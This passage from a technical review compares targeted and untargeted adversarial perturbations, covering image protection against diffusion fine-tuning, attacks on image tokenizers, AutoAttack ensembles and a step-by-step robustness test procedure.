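*Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) compared untargeted protections directly with targeted versions of the same methods soon after AdvDM. Ideally, the owner would fine-tune a model on pictures with each candidate perturbation and keep the perturbation that makes the model generate the worst pictures, but this would take far too long.

Anti-DreamBooth's main method, ASPL, alternates between two steps. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean pictures of the person and uses that copy to perturb the pictures being protected so that their denoising error rises. It then trains the main model on the perturbed pictures, so that the next round starts from a model closer to the one that someone misusing the pictures would have. A simpler method, FSMG, uses a single model fine-tuned once on clean pictures. The targeted versions, T-ASPL and T-FSMG, also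 pull the model's output towards a photograph of another person.

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and covered 50 people from each of two photo collections, with four protected pictures per person. The perturbation budget was 0.05, or about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. After DreamBooth training, the model generated 30 pictures of each person for each prompt. The table gives the share of these pictures in which software found no face, and how closely the faces it did find matched the real person. Better protection means a higher first number and a lower second one.

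| Protection | No face, VGGFace2 | Identity match, VGGFace2 | No face, CelebA-HQ | Identity match, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 0.63 | 10% | 0.68 |
| FSMG | 56% | 0.33 | 34% | 0.48 |
| ASPL | 63% | 0.33 | 31% | 0.50 |
| T-FSMG | 7% | 0.58 | 6% | 0.64 |
| T-ASPL | 7% | 0.57 | 6% | 0.64 |

The targeted versions gave almost no protection, as they barely changed the identity match. This is a fairer measure for them than the share of pictures without a face, because a complete success would produce clear portraits of somebody else, which would sharply lower the identity match.

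Protection also weakens when the training set includes pictures the owner never altered. Under ASPL, the share of generated pictures without a face fell from 63% to 29% when two of the four training pictures were clean, and to 8% when three were clean, about the same as with no protection.

### Where targets won

Zheng and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a budget of only 4/255. They protected 20 face photographs of each of five people and 20 paintings by each of five artists, then trained a LoRA on each set and generated 100 pictures. Their quality score measures how closely a generated picture matches the description "A bad photo of a person" (or "of a painting"), so a higher score means better protection. ACE* is ACE with a different target pattern.

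| Protection | Target | Bad-quality score, faces | No face | Identity match | Bad-quality score, paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.7 | 2% | 0.69 | 22.9 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | Yes | 27.5 | 2% | 0.72 | 37.5 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | Yes | 22.9 | 4% | 0.71 | 32.6 |
| AdvDM | No | 24.5 | 4% | 0.71 | 34.0 |
| ASPL | No | 33.6 | 33% | 0.48 | 46.7 |
| ACE | Yes | 31.5 | 100% | – | 40.5 |
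| ACE+ | Yes | 35.7 | 7% | 0.58 | 48.5 |
| ACE* | Yes | 32.8 | 75% | 0.47 | 76.5 |

With ACE, the software found no face in any generated picture, but ASPL beat ACE on both quality scores. ACE+ beat ASPL on quality but did clearly worse on both face measures. The paper does not explain why adding a term to ACE cut the share of pictures with no detected face from 100% to 7%. The test included only five people, so a few unusual training runs could have a large effect on the results. Zheng and colleagues also shortened ASPL's search to save time, which may have weakened it.

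Artists picked the worse of two generated pictures, one made under ACE protection and one under ASPL protection. They chose the ACE picture in 55% of 1,451 votes, a real but modest lead for ACE.

Targeted attacks have a more consistent advantage in the editing results. After SDEdit, the MS-SSIM between the edited face and the original was 0.82 under ASPL, 0.73 under ACE and 0.69 under ACE+. All three versions of ACE beat every other protection on both similarity measures, for faces and for paintings.

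An untargeted attack can do worse than a targeted one here without contradicting the definitions. The lower-bound relation from the two-pixel model compares responses of one unchanged model, so it does not cover what happens after retraining. ASPL maximises the denoising error while searching for a perturbation, but the evaluators score pictures from a model trained later.

### Why a consistent error might be easier to learn

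Le and colleagues suspected that untargeted perturbations might cancel each other out, because each picture can push the model in a different direction. Zheng and colleagues developed this into the hypothesis that fine-tuning reduces the denoising error on the protected pictures, so the model learns a bias that reverses that error. Under this hypothesis, the bias remains when the model generates new pictures and appears in them as a pattern. With a fixed target, the model learns the same bias from all the pictures.

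Suppose fine-tuning can only add one constant to every prediction. If four pictures have errors of 1, 1, 1 and 1, the best constant is −1, and every generated picture will carry that shift. If their errors are 2, −2, 2 and −2, the errors cancel and the best constant is 0. The second set scores four times as high on the untargeted objective, but fine-tuning on it doesn't change the model. A real network can learn a different correction for each picture, so the errors would cancel less completely.

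As evidence, Zheng and colleagues compared the original model's error on a protected picture with the fine-tuned model's error on the clean picture. Under ACE, the cosine similarity between the two errors was −0.30, where −1 would be an exact reversal and 0 no relation. The negative sign fits the hypothesis, but a cosine of that size means one error accounts for only about 9% of the other's squared length. For ASPL, they show images of the errors but report no number, so it is hard to tell how much the two methods differ.

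The hypothesis also cannot explain why ACE works against SDEdit, which edits one picture at a time without any training. The simpler argument about aiming at a bad picture fits that case better.

Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, accept the idea of a shared direction but find a flaw in ACE's squared distance. Let r be the protected picture's denoising error and q the error the owner wants. Then

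‖r − q‖² = ‖r‖² − 2⟨r, q⟩ + ‖q‖².

Minimising this expression rewards a larger r in the direction of q, but it also rewards a smaller r overall, and the person doing the fine-tuning wants a small error. If r is (1, 2) and q is (3, 0), the squared distance is 8. Raising the first entry of r to 3 cuts the distance to 4, but so does reducing the second entry to 0, which only makes the picture easier to learn. Park and colleagues therefore maximise ⟨r, q⟩/‖q‖, the length of r along the direction of q. They set q to the model's average error on the target image.

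### How much depends on the target

T-ASPL and ACE differ in both their objective and their target image. Zheng and colleagues tried each objective with three targets: a face, a painting and their own pattern. At a budget of 4/255, T-ASPL's objective failed with all three targets, while ACE's added visible texture with each and gave the most chaotic results with the pattern. They show only example pictures, but these suggest that T-ASPL's objective was a large part of why it failed.

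T-ASPL combines the untargeted objective with a term that pulls a slightly denoised code towards the target's code. The formula for the denoised code multiplies the network's prediction by the small amount of noise for one step, so the targeted term has little influence on the prediction. This may be why the term achieved so little.

T-ASPL worked somewhat better when Le and colleagues chose a target person whose face was very different from the reference's. The identity match on CelebA-HQ fell from 0.64 with a random target to 0.55, which was still higher than the 0.50 for untargeted ASPL.

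Changing only ACE's pattern made a larger difference than switching from ASPL to ACE. The original pattern, taken from Mist, repeats the Mist logo. ACE* instead repeats the NeurIPS conference logo on a black background, which raised the quality score on paintings from 40.5 to 76.5. Zheng and colleagues found that higher contrast always helped, while repeating the motif more densely helped only up to a point.

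Liang and Wu had also recommended high contrast, after testing four target images with Mist's targeted mode and DreamBooth. A black image gave the lowest FID, 326, and a photograph of a building the highest, 498. But the high-contrast logo pattern did worse on their other measure, with 26% of generated pictures resembling the originals, compared with 2% for a lower-contrast photograph of sculpture. Four images are too few to show whether high contrast generally works better.

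Owners who protect many pictures should probably use one target for all of them. *Glaze* advises artists to use the same target style for all their work, although the target image for each painting is a copy of that painting in the target style.

Some owners may want the model to learn a particular wrong face instead of a mess, for instance to prove that someone used their pictures. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory*, point out that T-ASPL tried this, whereas Mist and ACE use a target only to cause worse damage. Their own method fine-tunes a model on pictures of the target person and saves its weights along the way. It then perturbs the owner's pictures until training on them for a few steps leads to nearly the same weights. This is a supervised attack in which f includes the training. They report that the fine-tuned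 models produced the target identity with a budget of 0.05.

### Later comparisons, and a protection without a target

In 2026, two groups each tested many protections under common conditions. Park and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 12/255 and trained LoRAs for 20 people and 20 artists, with four pictures each. *VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its own protection, also called VOID, with 24 others at a budget of 8/255, using three fine-tuning and three editing methods on five datasets.

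The first two columns of numbers come from Park and colleagues, where lower is better. The identity score is zero for a picture without a face. The last two columns give FIDs from Qiu and colleagues, where higher is better. PDM, Park and colleagues' method, is a network trained to produce perturbations for their improved objective.

| Protection | Target | Identity score, faces | Style similarity, paintings | FID after fine-tuning | FID after editing |
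|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.443 | 0.379 | – | – |
| AdvDM | No | 0.345 | 0.359 | 53 | 40 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | No | 0.311 | 0.324 | 69 | 66 |
| ACE | Yes | 0.185 | 0.329 | 146 | 48 |
| Mist | Partly | 0.152 | 0.263 | 143 | 48 |
| PhotoGuard | Yes | 0.151 | 0.254 | 32 | 23 |
| PDM | Yes | 0.061 | 0.156 | – | – |
| VOID | No | – | – | 405 | 326 |

ACE clearly beat Anti-DreamBooth on faces, although Park and colleagues used a budget close to that of the 2023 experiments and the same number of pictures per person. So a larger budget or a smaller set of pictures can't be the main reason targeted attacks did worse in 2023. On paintings, the two methods were about equal in style similarity, but ACE did better on two other measures.

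PhotoGuard ranks near the top in one comparison and near the bottom in the other, probably because the two groups ran different PhotoGuard attacks. Park and colleagues list 4.9 gigabytes of memory and four seconds per picture, which fits the encoder attack. Qiu and colleagues list 33 gigabytes and 14 minutes, which fits the diffusion attack. If the groups did run different attacks, the diffusion attack does more damage to edits but protects less against fine-tuning.

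VOID has no target image, so its objective is untargeted, but it does not maximise the denoising error. It solves

maximise λ · Σᵢ σᵢ(xᵣ + e) − the average over t and ε of std(Δ_t) over all e with ‖e‖∞ ≤ δ.

The first term raises the encoder's standard deviations σᵢ, which are normally almost zero in these models, so the sampled code becomes mostly noise. Qiu and colleagues estimated that a change to the picture can move the standard deviations about eight times as far as the means in Stable Diffusion 1's encoder. Khan and Storkey's extra term for the standard deviations covers the same effect. Training on the mean instead of a sampled code would avoid this added noise.

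In the second term, Δ_t is the difference between the network's predictions with and without the text prompt. Generators amplify this difference to make a picture follow the prompt, and VOID reduces its spread. Adding the second term lowered the average FID slightly, from 366 to 350, but made the protection work better on models other than the one used to build it.

VOID's lead over the other protections is large, though the test conditions increased it. Qiu and colleagues ran the editing tests at step 700, after finding that ACE's FID falls from 168 at step 100 to 21 at step 700, while VOID's stays near 300. VOID was still well ahead at step 100, with an FID of 286. No comparison includes both VOID and PDM, so it is still unknown whether the best protection needs a target.

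Most of these results concern versions of Stable Diffusion. Qiu and colleagues also tested perturbations built using version 1.5 on two newer models with a different architecture, FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein. ACE scored 12 and 7, compared with 8 and 11 for random noise, so it had practically no effect. VOID scored 105 and 87, enough to distort the edits but far below its usual level.

Protections may leave the person recognisable even on the models they were designed for. *RotGuard* (2026) discusses several protections, including ACE and VOID, and reports that fine-tuned models can still learn and reproduce identities from protected pictures. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) found that, for several methods, processing a picture before training on it can also remove most of the protection's effect.

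## Choosing an attack for a robustness test

The right attack depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. The table compares the seven cases, and its last column shows what the other kind of attack added, or could have added where nobody ran it.

| Case | Question | Target? | Part attacked | Measure of success | What the other attack adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pixel linear model | How far can the code move, and which codes are within reach? | With and without | Encoder | Distance between codes | Each gave an answer the other could not |
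| Compression, Kos and colleagues | Can an attacker make the receiver see a chosen picture? | Yes | Encoder, sometimes with decoder | Share of reconstructions in the chosen class | The most damage possible, whatever picture results |
| VAEs, Kuzina and colleagues | Does a larger β or a deeper hierarchy help? | With and without; only with for NVAE in 2021 | Encoder | Latent distance and MS-SSIM | For NVAE, the largest shift, with no targets to pick |
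| Maximum damage, Camuto and colleagues | How large a perturbation can the model withstand? | No | Encoder and decoder | Reconstruction more than r from normal | Whether a small change of meaning is possible, such as a 3 becoming an 8 |
| GRILL, Ramanaik and colleagues | Have weak searches hidden damage? | No | Encoder, usually with decoder | L2 change in the reconstruction | A check of the search on a target known to be reachable |
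| Tokenizers, Bhagwatkar and colleagues | Does disturbing the tokens harm later tasks? | Mostly no | Encoder, before quantisation | Accuracy on those tasks | How often an attacker can force a chosen caption |
| Picture protection, Zheng and colleagues | Will a generator trained on the picture fail? | Yes | Denoising network | Quality and identity of generated pictures | A baseline, which won on some measures |

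A target can be the goal of an attack, as in the compression case, or only an aid to the search, as in ACE, where any bad picture counts as a success. An evaluator should therefore decide separately whether the question involves a particular result and whether targets would help the search.

### Rules for four situations where the use is known

If the evaluator fears a specific substitution, such as a different sum in a contract, the attack should be supervised. In the contract example, the target image should differ from the reference only in the sum, and the evaluator should score success by reading the sum in the reconstruction. Both the latent-space and output-space versions are worth trying, since either can fail where the other works. If the real attacker can choose the reference image too, the test should cover many references for each target.

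To estimate worst-case quality loss, the evaluator should run an unsupervised output-space attack with restarts. Any supervised attacks on the same references also help, because the change each one causes is a lower bound on the worst case.

An unsupervised output-space attack is the best default for comparing models. It needs no choice of targets, and it avoids latent distances, whose units differ between models. The evaluator should use several perturbation budgets, because a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 robust classifiers on small photographs at ten L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places.

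For adversarial training, an unsupervised attack is the practical choice because it needs neither labels nor targets. The final test should use a different and stronger attack, since a weaker one can overstate robustness. UniTok's accuracy, for example, was 62.5% under the label-free attack but 10.5% under AutoAttack.

In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) found an even larger drop for medical images. They trained encoders against a label-free attack and measured diagnostic performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a diseased image above a healthy one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The trained models averaged 0.80 to 0.92 under the same kind of attack. When the attack targeted the classifier's loss, the AUC fell to about zero for the three tokenizers with learned codebooks.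 The training used only 128 images per dataset, so training on more images might make the encoders more robust.

### When the downstream use is unknown

Someone who publishes an encoder may not know whether others will decode its codes into pictures or feed them directly into another model. Loughzali and colleagues tested both uses on X-rays, retinal photographs and pictures of skin lesions, using one classifier that took the reconstructed pictures as input and another that took the codes.

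The label-based attack raised the image classifier's loss. The label-free attack required only the tokenizer, and pushed each embedding across the nearest boundary between codebook entries and as far beyond it as possible. The table gives the AUC averaged over the three kinds of image.

| Tokenizer | Picture, no attack | Picture, label-based | Picture, label-free | Codes, no attack | Codes, label-based | Codes, label-free |
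|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 |
| MedITok | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| FSQ | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 |

Loughzali and colleagues conclude that the label-based and label-free attacks damage opposite uses. For the codes, only the MedITok results clearly fit that conclusion. On VQ-16, the label-based attack harmed the codes more than the label-free one did. The label-based attack also did not target the classifier that reads the codes, so a milder effect on the codes does not show that labels are useless for attacking them.

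The results still support testing both uses. Someone who ran only the label-free attack and looked only at reconstructions would have rated all four tokenizers as fairly robust. When the use is unknown, the evaluator should therefore run two unsupervised attacks, one on the latent space and one on the output space, and score both codes and outputs after each. Once the use is known, the evaluator should also run a label-based attack on it.

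As with TiTok, the number of changed tokens cannot replace these scores. In a control version, the label-free attack stopped pushing an embedding once its token had changed. This version changed 99.3% of MedITok's tokens, but the AUC on the codes was still 0.868. The full attack changed slightly fewer tokens, 98.6%, but lowered the AUC to 0.239.

The same attack worked on LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images and uses MedITok as its encoder. At a larger budget, only 1% of the model's answers stayed correct, compared with 98% under the control. In one case, the model labeled a malignant lesion benign. An unsupervised attack can thus happen to produce the substitution a tester fears, but if it doesn't, a supervised attack still might.

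### How AutoAttack uses targets

Researchers who test classifiers usually want to measure the share of images that stay correctly classified under every permitted perturbation. This measure is untargeted, but they often estimate it partly with targeted attacks. A classifier makes an error if any wrong class outscores the right one, so solving the targeted problem for every wrong class also solves the untargeted problem. Targeted attacks can also find errors that an untargeted search misses, because the untargeted search tends to pursue the wrong class that looks closest at first and can get stuck even when a permitted perturbation would produce a different wrong class.

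Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack from four attacks:

- One untargeted run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.
- Nine targeted runs of Auto-PGD on a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It divides the gap between two class scores by another such gap, so that rescaling all the scores has no effect.
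- Nine targeted runs of FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- One run of Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. An image counts as broken if any of AutoAttack's four attacks succeeds. For 48 of 49 models from published defences, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

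Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD and FAB, comparing nine targeted runs of each attack with five untargeted restarts. On colour photographs, the targeted version was stronger against 35 of 36 models for Auto-PGD and 29 of 32 for FAB. The untargeted version was usually stronger on handwritten digits.

The targeted attacks used 900 steps per image, compared with 500. The extra steps could explain some of their lead, though the same extra steps did not help them on the digits.

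The choice of loss can matter more than whether the attack is targeted. In its developers' own tests, one defence had 66.9% accuracy under attack. Under untargeted Auto-PGD, its accuracy was 69.6% with the cross-entropy loss and 36.6% with the DLR loss and five restarts. Adding targets lowered this to 29.7%, and using all four attacks together lowered it to 26.9%.

### Attack ensembles in 2026

Scionis and colleagues used an algorithm to set how much of the search went to targeted runs. They started with a pool of attacks that look for the smallest harmful perturbation. Each attack could have a basic run, random restarts and runs towards the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The target class only guided the search, and any wrong label counted as success. The algorithm repeatedly gave more computation to whichever run improved the result most relative to the computation it used.

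The table shows how it divided 12,000 network passes per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. The L0 norm is the number of changed entries, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

| Norm | Basic runs | Restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| L1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| L2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| L-infinity | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

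Targeted runs justified a large share of the computation for L0 and L2, but almost none for L1 and L-infinity. This is consistent with the 2020 results, because the attacks differ and restarts may find many of the same failures as targets. AutoAttack, which includes 18 targeted runs, was still slightly stronger than the new ensemble at the usual L-infinity budgets, by 0.2 percentage points on average over 13 models the algorithm had not seen. The new ensemble was stronger by 1.5 points at the usual L2 budgets. An evaluator should therefore include both restarts and targets unless a trial run shows that one of them adds nothing.

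### What carries over to models without classes

The main principle of running several different attacks and keeping the worst result for each image carries over to generative models. Auto-PGD does too, because it requires only an objective and its gradient. It starts with large steps. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and continues from the best perturbation so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the objective or if the best value has stalled.

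Random search is useful for autoencoders whose gradients vanish. On one classifier that blocked useful gradients, three gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to between 32% and 79%, while Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced it to 20%.

For classifiers with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step. The same method suits VAEs that sample their codes.

Generative models have no list of classes for an attack to target. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested an intermediate case, a model that answers questions in free text. They combined one untargeted run with two targeted ones, towards the answers "maybe" and "word", so the targeted runs covered only two of countless wrong answers. The DLR loss also has no equivalent for reconstructions, and FAB would need a threshold for how much damage counts as failure.

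A reconstruction can move in infinitely many directions, so no finite set of targets covers them all. Targets can still guide an unsupervised search if the attacker pushes towards them without stopping there. For Euclidean distance,

max over e of ‖f(xᵣ + e) − f(xᵣ)‖ = max over u of max over e of ⟨u, f(xᵣ + e) − f(xᵣ)⟩,

where u runs over all directions of length 1. A target image supplies one such direction, from f(xᵣ) to f(xₜ).

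In the two-pixel model, a supervised attack matches the target code (0.6, 0.8) exactly with the perturbation (0.2, 0.8), which moves the code by only 1. Pushing the code as far as possible in the same direction gives the perturbation (0.91, 0.41), which moves it by 2.77, close to the maximum of 3. Park and colleagues use this kind of objective to protect pictures.

### A test procedure

1. Write down the question, the layer or output to compare, the distance D, and the norm and size of the budget. State the pixel scale as well.
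2. Draw the reference images by a stated rule, such as at random with equal numbers from each class.
3. Draw targets by a stated rule too, unless the question specifies them. Reconstruct each target first, and drop any that a model cannot reproduce. Use the same references and targets for every model.
4. Fix the number of gradient steps per run and use it for both attacks. Auto-PGD plans its checkpoints around this number, so stopping a long run early is not the same as doing a short one.
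5. Run the unsupervised attack from several random starts and the supervised attack towards several targets. Keep the best perturbation from each run, even if it is not the last.
6. Score every altered image on its latent code and on its output. For supervised attacks, record both the distance to the target and the distance from the reference's normal response.
7. For each reference, report the largest change that any run of either attack caused. Report the supervised success rate and the closest approach to each target separately.

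### What the test costs

With 100 references, ten restarts and 50 steps per run, the unsupervised attack takes 100 × 10 × 50 = 50,000 gradient steps. The supervised attack takes the same number with ten targets per reference and one start per target, so running both takes 100,000 steps. Using ten restarts for every target would raise the supervised attack to 500,000 steps. Averaging 20 gradients per step would multiply the number of gradient computations by 20 in each case.

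Equal numbers of runs matter because the procedure keeps only the most damaging result, which favors an attack that gets more runs. The 2021 experiments on VAEs would not meet this requirement, because they used ten supervised attacks and six unsupervised attacks per reference. Even with equal numbers of steps, an output-space attack takes longer because it also has to run the decoder.

AutoAttack uses up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 random-search queries per image, compared with 1,000 steps for both attacks here. It can stop attacking an image once one of its attacks has changed the label. A test of reconstruction damage has no such stopping point unless the evaluator sets a threshold.

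Using fewer steps is sometimes safe. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports accuracies about 0.5% above the public leaderboard after reducing AutoAttack's runs from 100 steps to 40 and leaving out FAB. But the image encoder in *Margin-Drop Coordinates* looked far more robust after 10 steps than after 200. An evaluator using 50 steps can check whether that is enough by rerunning a few references with several times as many. If the damage still grows noticeably, 50 steps are too few.

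An evaluator comparing two models can also sometimes end the search early, as Scionis and colleagues describe for classifiers. If a new model already does worse after a third of the search than the old one did after all of it, the evaluator can reject the new model, because more searching cannot improve its result.

### Common errors

Comparing the two attacks at different budgets is a mistake, and differences in pixel scale can make it easy to miss. Loughzali and colleagues use a budget of 2/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, which allows a change of one brightness level. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same number allows a change of two levels.

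An average over easy and impossible targets mostly reflects the choice of targets. The four supervised attacks on the two-pixel model ended at distances of 0, 1, 3 and 9 from their targets, an average of 3.25. Without the target at (0, 10), the average for the same model falls to 1.33.

Another error is to test a defence with perturbations built for the undefended model. Loughzali and colleagues defended tokenizers by retraining the encoder, the decoder or both. These defences scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in such tests, but attacks that computed gradients through the defended model reduced the AUC on reconstructed images to about zero for every tokenizer except FSQ.
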